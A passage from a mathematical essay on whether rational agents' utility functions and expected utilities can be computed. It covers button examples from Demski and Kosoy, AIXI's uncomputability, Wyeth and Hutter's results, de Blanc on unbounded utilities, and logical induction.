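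### One number settles the matter

Let p be the probability that anyone ever presses the button. The expected utility is 20p − 10, so it is computable exactly when p is.

Suppose an algorithm can compute the probability of a first press on each day, as in both examples. Then p is computable exactly when an algorithm can find, for any margin of error, a day N after which the probability of a first press is below that margin. If it can find N, it can approximate p by adding the probabilities for days 1 to N. Conversely, if it can compute p, it can find N by adding daily probabilities until it confirms that the total is within the margin of p. In Demski's example, the probability of a first press after day N is 1/2^(N+1), so ten days are enough for an accuracy of a thousandth. In Kosoy's example, a suitable day exists for every margin, but no algorithm can compute one from any given margin.

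In Kosoy's example, the agent's beliefs must give the wait for a press, when one comes, an infinite average. If the average were finite, some whole number m would be at least as large, and the chance of a first press after day N would be at most m/N, which would make p computable. Someone waiting for an arbitrary computation to finish might have such beliefs, though someone waiting for a bus normally wouldn't.

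Kosoy asked about all the expectations an agent might need as it learns more. For the button, they are all computable if p is. Suppose the agent learns evidence E, and can compute both the probability of E and the probability of E together with a first press by any given day. The probability of E together with a first press after day N can't exceed the probability of a first press after day N. The agent can therefore use the same method to find a suitable N, allowing for the division by the probability of E.

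However, the agent's ranking of events doesn't always fix p. Probabilities and values can often change together without altering any preference, by Bolker's uniqueness theorem, which Broome states. Suppose we take the agent that gives probability 1/2 to ever pressing, multiply the probability of every way of pressing by 3/2 and of every way of never pressing by 1/2, and keep the values 10 and −10. Then p becomes 3/4, and the chance of ever pressing after three days without a press rises from 1/9 to 3/11. But the odds of pressing triple given every event, so an agent that cares only about the button ranks events exactly as before.

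Could some such change make the expectations in Kosoy's example computable? It couldn't if the agent also ranks events that involve separate coin tosses. Choose a day k by which a press has some positive probability s, and let r be the probability of some result of the tosses. Compare two events:

- The computer presses by day k, or it never presses and the tosses give that result.
- Anything at all happens.

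The odds of a press are s to r(1 − Ω) given the first event and Ω to 1 − Ω given the second, so the agent prefers the first exactly when r is less than s/Ω. An algorithm that could confirm all the agent's strict preferences could compute s/Ω by calibration, and hence Ω. Since Ω is uncomputable, no algorithm can confirm them all, whatever numbers we use to represent the ranking.

Demski has blamed the difficulty on countable additivity, which makes p equal to the sum of the daily probabilities. In a reply to a reader, Demski argued that agents can't enforce this rule because they can only adjust finitely many beliefs at a time. Without countable additivity, an agent facing Kosoy's program can set p to any number from Ω to 1. If it chooses a simple fraction, the expected utility is easy to compute.

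The drawback is that the agent never becomes convinced that no press will come, however long it waits. Suppose Ω were 0.6 and the agent set p to 0.8. As days passed without a press, its confidence in an eventual press would fall towards 0.5 but never below it, even though the daily probabilities it accepts for the remaining days add up to less and less.

Bolker's continuity axiom also excludes such beliefs. Under this axiom, if a growing sequence of events eventually covers an event A, and A ranks strictly between two others, then so does every event in the sequence from some point on. The events "a press by day n, or no press ever" grow until they cover every possibility. Given these events, the odds of a press approach 3 to 1 (0.6 to 0.2), while the overall odds are 4 to 1 (0.8 to 0.2). If any event has odds between the two, the beliefs violate the axiom. So the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, with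 its usual axioms, is not an answer to Kosoy's example. Demski ultimately prefers to replace those axioms with logical induction, a method for forming beliefs that are hard to exploit.

### Do people have preferences about forever?

Kosoy doubts that a theory of rational agents needs uncomputable utility functions, and would rather understand the computable case thoroughly before generalising. In an exchange with Demski about the essay, Kosoy called discontinuous utility functions strange and poorly motivated. Demski replied that the aim was to allow all preferences that can't be exploited, to avoid ruling out things that people value.

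Some ordinary wishes seem discontinuous. A woman might want her language never to die out, and no finite record of its speakers would show that her wish had come true. She could make her utility computable by caring less about later centuries, just as the agent with the button could value a first press on day t at 20 × 0.99ᵗ − 10, but she would then want something different. One reader of Demski's essay similarly argued that being easier to optimise doesn't make a goal the agent's own. Another replied that an agent's judgements determine its utility function, and that a computable agent makes only computable judgements. The random program shows why this reply matters. If the agent's judgements are its rankings of events, a computable agent can have Demski's first set of preferences, but it can't have all of the preferences in Kosoy's example.

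Behaviour could never prove that someone's utility is discontinuous in this way. Suppose an agent with countably additive beliefs reveals finitely many strict preferences between events, and we replace its utility with one that gives 10 for a press by day N and −10 otherwise. As N grows, the expected utility of each event approaches its original value, so for a large enough N all the revealed preferences stay the same. The new utility is computable because the first N days determine it. The woman's choices so far are compatible with caring only about the next billion years, even if she would reject that description.

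Demski and Kosoy also disagree about what worlds should contain. Demski argues that if a world is an arrangement of quarks and the agent values beauty, the utility function has to include a way to detect beauty in that arrangement. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory lets the agent assign value to beauty directly. Kosoy agrees that the problem is real but thinks the theory offers only a hint of a solution, because it doesn't specify what language the events come from or how their values should change with new observations. Kosoy's own proposal, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps a utility function and replaces ordinary expectations with a more cautious kind.

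Demski also argues for giving up utility functions on worlds because people may never finish working out what they value. They can always think of a new consideration that their picture of a world left out, or try to reconcile two outlooks that describe different things. Kosoy answers that human preferences are only partly coherent and change over time. Kosoy thinks an AI system should learn how they change, and sees no reason to expect a mathematical theory of rationality to predict those changes.

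In a later reply on the same page, Demski writes that the computability requirement made the reductive view more extreme than necessary. The essay combined three separate points: that beliefs can attach directly to events, that values can too, and that uncomputable utility functions seem less strange once expectations about events come first. Demski also concedes to another reader that the essay offers an alternative to one view of utility functions and doesn't refute utility functions in general. Kosoy's example doesn't undermine the first two points, but it limits the third to agents whose beliefs about the distant future make p computable.

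### When no policy is best

Kosoy's other objection to discontinuous utilities is that an agent may have no best policy. Suppose first pressing a button on day t is worth 1 − 1/t, and never pressing it is worth 0. The payoff rises every day, so there is no best day to press. Choosing the day at random doesn't help, because the average payoff is still less than 1 and some fixed day beats it. An agent that waits whenever waiting could lead to something better will wait forever and get 0.

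If the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations each day, continuity guarantees a best policy. Some sequence of policies has expected utilities that approach the least upper bound over all policies. Infinitely many of these policies agree about the first day, infinitely many of those agree about the second, and so on. The policy that follows these agreements matches infinitely many members of the sequence over any finite number of days, so by continuity its expected utility equals the bound. With infinitely many actions, there may be no best policy even if utility is computable. For example, an agent that receives 1 − 1/n for naming a positive whole number n can always do better by naming a larger one.

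A best policy can also exist when utility is discontinuous. With Demski's original button, for example, pressing on the first day is a best policy. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, an essay about evaluating every possible universe, suggests a condition weaker than continuity, called upper semicontinuity. It allows a history to be much better than the histories that agree with it for a long time, but not much worse. For example, an agent could value T years of life at 1 − e^(−T), and eternal life at 2. No algorithm can compute this utility from a history, since no finite record shows that a life will last forever. A best policy still exists by the same argument as before, because the policy at the end of the construction can only be better than continuity would make it.

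Where there is no best policy, Demski suggests aiming for a limited loss. Pressing on day 100 comes within 0.01 of anything the agent could achieve. This doesn't work if the button pays t on day t, because pressing on any fixed day gives up an unlimited amount. The agent could also use a coin to press on day 2 with probability 1/2, on day 4 with probability 1/4, on day 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, for an expected payoff of 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Broome explains that the Jeffrey–Bolker theory permits unbounded utilities because it doesn't let the agent construct gambles with arbitrary probabilities. But an agent with this button and a coin can construct such a gamble, to which the theory can't assign a value.

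With the button worth 1 − 1/t, whether the agent ever presses can depend on whether it doubts that it will. Suppose it again gives probability 1/2 to never pressing and 1/2^(t+1) to first pressing on day t. Pressing on day 1 is worth 0, so it waits. On day 2, pressing is worth 1/2. Waiting would leave only a 1/5 chance of ever pressing, so waiting is worth less than 1/5, and the agent presses. Any agent with countably additive beliefs and some doubt that it will ever press eventually does, because the probability it gives to never pressing approaches 1 as it waits.

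By contrast, an agent that is certain it will press some day keeps waiting, because each day it expects to press later with a better result. Demski observes that the belief that it will press some day is coherent even when false, and that an agent using logical induction could also put off pressing forever. However long the agent waits, it has seen only finitely many days without a press, which is consistent with pressing tomorrow.

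## If a utility function is not computable, can it be approximated?

An algorithm can approximate many uncomputable utility functions, but there is no way to tell how close its approximations are. Some utility functions cannot be approximated even in this way.

Suppose an astronomer listens every day for a signal from another civilisation. We can write her history as an endless sequence, with a 1 for each day she receives a signal and a 0 for every other day. For each goal in the table, the utility is 1 if her history meets the goal and 0 otherwise.

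| Goal | What an algorithm can produce as it reads the history | Term |
|---|---|---|
| A signal arrives by day 30 | The utility, to any requested accuracy | Computable |
| A signal arrives at some time | Numbers that converge to the utility and never fall | Lower semicomputable |
| No signal ever arrives | Numbers that converge to the utility and never rise | Upper semicomputable |
| Exactly one signal ever arrives | Numbers that converge to the utility but may rise and fall | Limit computable |
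| Signals arrive infinitely often | Nothing that always converges to the utility | Not limit computable |

### From a deadline to "infinitely often"

An algorithm can settle the first goal by reading 30 days. If only finitely many things can happen each day, every computable utility function that takes only the values 0 and 1 has a deadline like this. Schulte and Juhl (1996) explain why in *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*. Without a deadline, arbitrarily long records would leave the question open. Some endless history would then match such records over any finite number of days, by the same argument that gave a best policy for continuous utilities, and the algorithm would never answer on that history. If infinitely many things can happen in a day, there may be no deadline. For example, if a letter on the first day can name any whole number as the deadline, the utility is still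 computable, but no single deadline covers every letter.

For "a signal arrives at some time", the algorithm outputs 0 until it reads a signal, and 1 from then on. For "no signal ever arrives", it outputs 1 until it reads a signal, and 0 from then on. Until a signal arrives, either output may be wrong by 1. If we could approximate the same utility from both below and above, we could compute it by waiting until the two approximations were close together.

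For "exactly one signal", the algorithm switches from 0 to 1 at the first signal and back to 0 at the second. It changes its output at most twice, so the output converges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes this kind of success with William James's phrase that "no bell tolls" when an inquirer reaches the right answer. No algorithm can approximate this utility from one side only. An approximation from below would have to rise above 0 after a single signal, and a second signal would then make it too high. An approximation from above would have to fall below 1 in a silent history, where it would be too low if exactly one signal came later.

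Schulte and Juhl use an imaginary demon to show that "infinitely often" is harder still. Suppose an algorithm guesses the utility each day, and the demon sends a signal the next day if and only if the guess is 1/2 or less. If the guesses are all above 1/2 from some day on, the signals stop and the utility is 0. Otherwise, infinitely many guesses are 1/2 or less, so there are infinitely many signals and the utility is 1. In both cases, the guesses don't converge to the utility.

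Assigning different utilities doesn't help, because any utility function for this preference has exactly two values, and the demon can use a fraction between them. More computing power doesn't help either, because the argument applies to any method of guessing from finite records, even one that no algorithm can carry out.

But knowing more about the possible histories can help. Suppose the astronomer knows that, from some day on, she will receive either a signal every day or no signals at all. If she guesses 1 on days with a signal and 0 on days without one, her guesses will converge to the utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. An ornithologist can settle on the right hypothesis by switching hypotheses whenever more than 70% of the swans seen so far are the other colour.

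### The limit lemma

We can classify utility functions on options with finite descriptions in the same way. The agent that prefers programs that halt, and is otherwise indifferent, has a lower semicomputable utility function, because we can run each program and estimate its utility as 0 until it halts and 1 afterwards.

Limit computation is more powerful than ordinary computation. By Shoenfield's limit lemma, a function from whole numbers to whole numbers is limit computable if and only if an algorithm with an oracle for the halting problem can compute it. Dartmouth's course notes *Math 29* (2022) prove both directions.

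First, suppose an algorithm computes the function with the oracle. We can replace the oracle with guesses. At stage s, we guess that a program halts if and only if it has halted within s steps. The original computation makes only finitely many queries to the oracle, so from some stage on, our guesses for those queries are all correct, and so is the result.

Now suppose we have guesses that converge to the right value. For each stage s, we can write a program that halts if it finds a later guess different from the guess at stage s. We ask the oracle whether this program halts, for s = 1, 2, 3 and so on. When the oracle first answers no, the guess at that stage is the right value. For real-valued utilities, the program looks for a later guess that differs by more than the error we allow.

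Even an oracle for the halting problem can't compute every utility function. Suppose an agent assigns utility 1 to programs that print infinitely many symbols and 0 to all others. If some algorithm's guesses converged to these utilities, we could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own text and prints a symbol each time the guess is 1/2 or less. If the guesses converged to 1, the program would print only finitely many symbols, so its utility would be 0. If they converged to 0, it would print infinitely many, so its utility would be 1. No algorithm's guesses can therefore converge to this utility function, and a halting oracle can't compute it either, because any function computable with that oracle is the limit of some algorithm's guesses.

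For infinite histories, the lemma needs a different form. An algorithm with an oracle for the halting problem still can't compute whether a signal ever arrives, because it must answer after reading finitely many days. *A Galois connection between Turing jumps and limits* (2018) describes the corresponding result, in which the algorithm receives extra information about its input. In the astronomer's case, that information includes whether a program that searches her history for a signal ever halts, which determines whether the goal is met.

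### Rough approximations and one-sided bounds

If a utility function takes only the values 0 and 1, a rough approximation is as hard to compute as the exact function. An algorithm that always came within 0.4 of the right value would also give the exact value, since an answer above 1/2 would mean 1 and an answer below 1/2 would mean 0. The same is true for any two values and any fixed error smaller than half the gap between them. With an allowed error of exactly half the gap, the problem is trivial, because the midpoint is always an acceptable answer.

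Without a gap, rough approximations can be much easier. Suppose the nth bet in an endless series pays 2⁻ⁿ dollars if the nth program halts and nothing otherwise. No algorithm can compute every payoff to any requested accuracy, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. But if errors of up to a cent are acceptable, a program can store the payoffs of the first six bets in a table and value all the others at zero.

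One-sided approximations may not let an agent tell which of two options is better. Suppose one contract pays a dollar if program p halts and another pays a dollar if program q halts. An algorithm can approximate both payoffs from below. But the first contract is better exactly when p halts and q runs forever, and no algorithm can confirm every such case. The same is true with the contracts swapped. In general, an option known only to be worth at least 0.3 may still turn out to be better than one known only to be worth at least 0.6.

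If an agent's guesses converge to the value of each option, the better of two options will have the higher guess from some point on. If the options tie, however, which one has the higher guess may keep changing forever. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of AIXI* that it is hard to determine that two options tie, even though choosing between them is easy.

An agent can avoid this problem by accepting a small loss. Suppose it changes its provisional choice only when the guess for another option is higher by more than 0.01. Once the guesses have almost stopped moving, each change improves the true value by nearly 0.01 or more. With finitely many options, the agent can therefore change only finitely many more times, and its final choice is within about 0.01 of the best.

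### AIXI

An expected utility can also be approximated from one side. In Kosoy's example of a random program that controls a button, an algorithm can approximate the expected utility from below by adding up the probabilities of programs as they halt.

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of an agent that could learn to act well in almost any environment. At each step it chooses an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. An environment assigns probabilities to the next percept, given everything that has happened so far. AIXI gives a positive weight to every environment whose probabilities are lower semicomputable. The usual weight is 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. AIXI then follows the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards for less. AIXI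 is uncomputable, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls "the big crux".

Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that AIXI is uncomputable. If an algorithm could compute AIXI's actions, a computable environment could use it to predict them. This environment gives no reward as long as AIXI acts as predicted, and the maximum reward forever once it does anything else. Because the environment is computable, AIXI gives it some weight w above zero. AIXI would always act as predicted and receive no reward, so its expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, would eventually fall below w. But departing from the prediction would have an expected reward of at least w, so AIXI would not be following the best policy.

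*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces AIXI's total reward with a more general utility function on histories. The difficulty is that some of the environments AIXI considers predict only the beginning of a history.

This happens because an algorithm that approximates AIXI's beliefs has to list the programs that describe environments. Some of these programs might make predictions for a hundred steps and then run forever without making another. No algorithm can identify and remove all such programs. As a result, the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than the probability of the history so far. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, the first symbol is 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, and the remaining 1/2 belongs to no symbol.

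### Death or ignorance

Researchers usually interpret the missing probability as the chance that the interaction ends, which they often call death. The agent then needs a utility for every finite history as well as every infinite one. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. They suggest that it could instead represent ignorance, meaning that the history continues but the agent has no idea how.

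On the ignorance interpretation, the missing probability could belong to any continuation, so many probability distributions fit the agent's beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, which here equals the expected utility under the worst of these distributions. In effect, the agent assumes the worst possible continuation when its predictions end. They acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify this pessimism.

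The two interpretations can favour different actions. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but half the time the environment stops before the reward arrives. A reward at step t is multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If stopping means death, always choosing the risky action is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the safe action is better. But if the history continues and every reward is 1 or 2, the worst continuation still gives 1 at each remaining step. This adds another 2/3, so the risky action is worth 4/3 and is better. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two interpretations agree whenever the possible rewards include 0 and none is negative, because the worst continuation then adds nothing.

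### When expected utility has an approximation from below

Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous because a discontinuous one may have no best policy, as with the button worth 1 − 1/t if pressed on day t. If finite histories have utilities too, a long history that ends must have nearly the same utility as any endless history that begins with it. This excludes an agent that values eternal life at 1 and every finite life at 0.

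Their Theorem 16 concerns utility functions on infinite histories that are continuous, lower semicomputable and never negative. If the probabilities of the histories that a policy produces are also lower semicomputable, so is the policy's expected utility under the Choquet integral. If the environment's probabilities are lower semicomputable, so is the expected utility of the best policy.

The proof relies on the worst-case utility of a history, which is the utility of its worst possible continuation. As a history grows, it has fewer possible continuations, so its worst-case utility can rise but never fall. The expected utility is therefore the worst-case utility at the start, plus the sum of all later rises, each multiplied by the probability of reaching it. Since no rise is negative, better lower bounds on the probabilities can only increase the total. The algorithm doesn't have the exact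 worst-case utilities, but it can approximate them from below. To confirm that every continuation of a history has a utility above some fraction, it searches for a length at which all the continuations have already passed that fraction. If the worst-case utility is above the fraction, such a length exists, because only finitely many things can happen at each step.

This reasoning doesn't use continuity, which matters only for whether a best policy exists. The goal "a signal arrives at some time" is discontinuous, but an algorithm can still approximate its probability from below, as it can approximate Ω.

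The theorem may not hold if the agent treats missing probability as death and some rewards are negative. A negative reward reduces the total as the history grows, so better lower bounds on the probabilities can reduce the expected utility. If no reward is positive, an algorithm can approximate the expected utility from above but usually not from below.

Learning from experience is another exception. To update its beliefs, an agent divides by the probability of what it has observed. A better lower bound on that probability makes the quotient smaller, so updated expectations are in general only limit computable. The agent can skip the division when choosing a policy, because it would divide the value of every policy by the same number. Wyeth and Hutter also note that a policy that was best at the start remains best after every history with nonzero probability.

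### Choosing actions with these approximations

Lower bounds on the values of AIXI's actions don't show which action is best. Leike and Hutter prove that a version of AIXI that accepts a small loss is limit computable, so its provisional choices eventually settle on nearly optimal actions. They argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, since a computer can then run the approximation and stop at any time with a provisional answer. Wyeth and Hutter say their theorem does not directly improve on Leike and Hutter's result.

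The result depends on how AIXI counts rewards. Hutter's original definition for an endless future ignores any reward in a history that ends. An agent using this definition would choose a reward of 0.01 followed by an endless future with no rewards over a reward of 1 followed by the end of the environment. Leike and Hutter show that, for some choices of the programming language behind AIXI's weights, even a version of this agent that is allowed to be slightly suboptimal isn't limit computable. Their limit computable version counts every reward the agent receives, whether or not the history continues.

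Even an agent that is allowed to fall short of the optimal value by a fixed amount can be uncomputable. Leike and Hutter construct weights under which AIXI sometimes faces a choice about the nth program on a list. One action gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 1 if the program halts and ends the environment if it doesn't. The values of the two actions always differ by at least 1/8, even after accounting for everything else AIXI considers possible. An agent that always lost less than 1/9 would therefore always choose the better action, and its choices would solve the halting problem.

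In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) recommend a variant of AIXI called reflective AIXI. This agent considers environments that can use a special oracle, and it can itself be part of such an environment. Such an oracle is limit computable, so a randomised algorithm can approximate the agent with provisional answers that eventually become right. But reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power.

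### Unbounded utilities

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, shows that an agent with beliefs like AIXI's may have no useful expected utilities at all if its utility function is unbounded. The proof makes three assumptions:

- Utility depends only on what the agent perceives.
- The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and an algorithm can compute a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's program.
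- For any number, however large, some finite series of perceptions guarantees a utility above it, and an algorithm can find such a series.

Under these assumptions, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If the utility function is also unbounded below in the same way, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

For example, suppose the astronomer's utility is t if the first signal arrives on day t, and 0 if no signal ever arrives. For each program that halts and outputs a whole number m, there is an environment that sends the first signal on day m, whatever she does. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. B outgrows every computable function. If a computable function f were always at least as large as B, we could write a program that outputs f(k) + 1, where k is the program's own place on the list, and B(k) would be larger than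 f(k).

By the second assumption, there is a computable function r such that each environment built from the first n programs has a probability of at least 1/r(n). Since B(n) exceeds r(n) for infinitely many n, infinitely many environments each contribute more than 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. The astronomer's actions don't affect these environments, so the expected utility is infinite under every policy. Waiting doesn't help, because infinitely many of these environments remain possible as long as no signal has arrived, and the sum is still infinite.

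De Blanc suggests that the simplest solution is a bounded utility function, which guarantees finite expected utilities. Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous, which already makes it bounded when there are finitely many possible actions and percepts at each step. The astronomer's utility function is not continuous, because as the first signal comes later, the histories approach the silent history while their utilities grow without limit.

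The other options are to consider fewer environments, to let utility depend on more than perceptions, or to use an uncomputable utility function. De Blanc's example of an uncomputable function is the length of the shortest program that generates everything the agent perceives. This function is unbounded, but no algorithm can find perceptions that guarantee a high value, so the proof doesn't apply. De Blanc states that its expected value is finite for every policy, but this depends on the agent's beliefs. It is true for computable policies if the nth program has probability 2⁻ⁿ, because describing the nth program takes only about log n binary digits. With AIXI's usual weights, however, perceptions that take about n digits to describe have a total probability of at least some constant divided by n². They therefore add at least a constant divided by n to the expected value, and the sum of these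 amounts over all n is infinite.

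## Can a computable agent be consistent about every choice?

No algorithm can make coherent choices among all bets on mathematical statements, because it would have to be certain of every theorem of arithmetic. Even in simpler settings, an agent that can compute its utility function may be unable to find its best option, or may take far too long to do so.

### Finding the best option

Suppose rice costs $1 a kilo and an agent has $1 to spend, so it can buy any amount from 0 to 1 kilo. The agent's utility function can be computable even though every best amount is uncomputable. Richter and Wong cite a 1958 paper by the logician Georg Kreisel for examples of this kind.

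To construct one, we cover every computable amount with a short interval. We run all programs side by side and request from the nth one an approximation with an error below 2⁻ⁿ⁻³. If it ever outputs a fraction, we draw an interval that extends 2⁻ⁿ⁻³ on either side. Every computable amount lies inside some interval, because some program approximates it. But the lengths of the intervals add up to at most 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 1/4, so most amounts between 0 and 1 lie outside all of them.

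Now let the jth interval we find lower the utility of each amount x inside it by 2⁻ʲ times the distance from x to the nearer end of the interval. This utility function is computable, since the first j intervals determine it to within 2⁻ʲ. Amounts outside all the intervals have the maximum utility, 0, and every computable amount has a utility below 0. In Richter and Wong's model, which contains only computable quantities, the agent therefore has no best amount.

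The agent can still get as close to the maximum as it likes. To come within 0.001, it can try one fraction after another until it confirms that one has a utility above −0.001.

The utility function in this example has infinitely many dips. Richter and Wong rule out dips by requiring the function to be quasi-concave, so that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than both. They prove that a computable quasi-concave utility function has a computable best bundle for all computable prices and incomes. With one good, the best amounts form either an interval or a single point. An interval contains a fraction, which is computable. If there is a single best amount, an algorithm can close in on it by comparing pairs of amounts. Whenever it confirms that b is better than some smaller amount a, the best amount must be above a, because otherwise a would lie between the best amount and b and be worse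 than both. Similar comparisons give upper bounds.

This proof does not give a single algorithm that works for every budget. A shopper who regards two brands of rice as identical buys only the cheaper one. When the prices cross, her best bundle jumps from all of one brand to all of the other, which no computable function can do. The algorithm described earlier, which finds the best bundle from prices and income, therefore works only when the best bundle is unique.

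Ties also cause trouble with only two options. Suppose an agent can take x dollars or y dollars and learns both amounts through better and better approximations. If x and y are both exactly 1, the agent must choose after seeing finitely many approximations. Those approximations would also fit a case in which the amount it rejected is slightly larger, and in that case it would choose wrongly. So no algorithm always picks a best option, even if it may break ties either way. As before, an algorithm can succeed if a small loss is acceptable. An agent that approximates both amounts to within half a cent and takes the one with the larger approximation loses at most a cent.

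Lewis (1981), in *Recursive Rational Choice*, proved a more general theorem about choice functions, which specify what an agent would choose from each menu. Lewis calls a choice function rational if, under some preference relation, the chosen options are exactly those at least as good as everything else on the menu. In the theorem, the options form a continuum, the agent knows them through approximations by fractions, and the menus come from a restricted family. No Turing machine can compute a rational choice function in this setting. Gerald Kramer had proved a similar result in 1974 for machines with finite memory. Lewis concludes that representing rational choice in computable terms is different from having a procedure to carry it out.

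### Bets on mathematical facts

Suppose we offer an agent a dollar for correctly answering YES or NO when asked whether a program p halts. An agent that always chose the answer that pays more would solve the halting problem, so no algorithm can be such an agent.

But this asks for more than coherence, which only requires an agent's probabilities to fit together. Someone who bets on heads and loses has not been incoherent, and an agent could likewise give p a 30% chance of halting and bet accordingly. However, the laws of probability allow no doubt about what follows from what. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfectly coherent agent must be at least as sure of this as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

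No algorithm can meet this requirement for all of arithmetic. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A sentence is a theorem if the axioms prove it, and refutable if they prove its negation. No computable assignment of probabilities gives 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence.

The first step is to show that no algorithm can answer "yes" for every program that outputs 1, "no" for every program that outputs 0, and either "yes" or "no" for every other program. If such an algorithm existed, we could write a program q that runs it on q's own text, outputs 0 if the answer is "yes", and outputs 1 if the answer is "no". The algorithm would be wrong about q in both cases. Logicians call the set of programs that output 1 and the set of programs that output 0 computably inseparable.

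If p outputs 1, the sentence "p outputs 1" is a theorem, because the axioms are strong enough to verify every step of a finished computation. If p outputs 0, the sentence is refutable for the same reason. With a computable assignment of the kind we want, we could compute the sentence's probability to within 1/4, then answer "yes" if the result was above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. This procedure would separate the two sets of programs, which is impossible.

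Allowing some doubt doesn't help. With slightly better approximations, the same proof rules out a computable assignment that gives every theorem at least 51% and every refutable sentence at most 49%.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, reach the main result by a different route. Starting from coherent probabilities, they go through all sentences in order and for each one keep either it or its negation, so that the sentences kept so far have a positive probability of all being true. If the probabilities were computable, this would give a computable, complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out. Approximating the probabilities from below is also impossible, because the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. A lower bound for one therefore gives an upper bound for the other,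 which would make the probabilities computable.

Coherent probabilities can, however, be limit computable. With an oracle for the halting problem, we can go through the sentences and accept each one unless it contradicts the axioms together with the sentences already accepted, in which case we accept its negation. Giving accepted sentences probability 1 and the others 0 is coherent, and averaging several of these assignments gives less extreme probabilities. Mercier and colleagues consider limit computability nearly useless here, because nobody can tell how far the current guess is from the final value.

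The problem gets worse if we add another natural requirement: the probability that every number has some property must equal the limit of the probabilities that the first n numbers all have it. If program p never halts, the axioms prove that it hasn't halted by step 1, by step 2 and so on. The agent is certain of each, so it must also be certain that p never halts, and its probabilities would solve the halting problem. Mercier and colleagues prove that an agent meeting this requirement must be certain of every truth of arithmetic, and that no formula of arithmetic can define its probabilities.

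These results also apply to an agent that has preferences but no explicit probabilities. If an algorithm could confirm all of the agent's strict preferences between bets on sentences and lotteries with known odds, we could compute the agent's probabilities by comparing the bets with the lotteries.

The agent could avoid this problem by treating bets on different sentences as unrelated options, even when the sentences are provably equivalent. It might then satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. But someone who knew a proof the agent had missed could sell it a bet that was certain to lose.

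### Beliefs that are hard to exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a weaker standard, called the logical induction criterion. Under it, others can profit from the agent's ignorance of mathematics, but no one with limited computing time can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

Each day, the agent sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction adds theorems to a public list. Traders are programs that decide each day how many shares to buy or sell based on the prices. A trader's computing time on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

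We judge a trader by valuing its cash and shares under every assignment of truth values consistent, by elementary logic, with the theorems listed so far. The trader exploits the agent if these values are bounded below but not above. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader exploits it.

For example, suppose the agent always sells shares in a particular theorem for 40 cents. A trader could buy one share a day. Once the theorem was on the list, the trader would be sure of a 60-cent profit on each share and could go on buying forever. A logical inductor's price for any theorem must therefore approach $1.

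Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can set such prices. They begin with a single trader and look for prices at which it can't make money. Their rule raises the price of each sentence the trader wants to buy and lowers the price of each one it wants to sell. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these prices to keep the trader's profit on day n below 2⁻ⁿ dollars, and therefore below $1 in total.

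The algorithm handles all traders at once by giving each one a limited budget and combining them into a single large trader, with smaller and smaller weights for traders further down the list. If any individual trader could exploit the prices, the combined trader could too, but the algorithm chooses prices that the combined trader cannot exploit.

The fixed-point theorem requires each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. This requirement matters for a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought shares below 50 cents and sold them otherwise would profit at any price. A continuous trader can't switch abruptly from buying to selling, so at some price in between it does neither.

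Logical inductors learn many patterns long before they could verify them by proof. If no fast method can predict distant digits of π, the probability a logical inductor assigns to "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10% as n grows. If a program's outputs always fall in a certain range, its probabilities come to reflect this even for inputs on which no one has run the program. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one way for an agent to judge what an unfamiliar program will do before any proof is available.

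The prices converge to coherent probabilities. The theorem about Peano arithmetic implies that these limiting probabilities are uncomputable, and that the prices on any given day are not coherent. On any given day, Garrabrant and colleagues' construction assigns a price of zero to all but finitely many sentences, and so to infinitely many theorems.

The criterion permits any finite amount of bad betting, so an agent could lose its entire fortune in the first thousand years and still be a logical inductor. The criterion also gives no protection against traders with more computing time. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is impractically slow and that its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. The algorithm also doesn't prioritize questions by importance, so an agent with one urgent decision can't focus its effort there.

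Logical inductors also don't always become certain of a true generalisation as they see more and more instances of it. No computable method whose beliefs are coherent in the limit can do this for every true generalisation.

### When the best option takes too long to find

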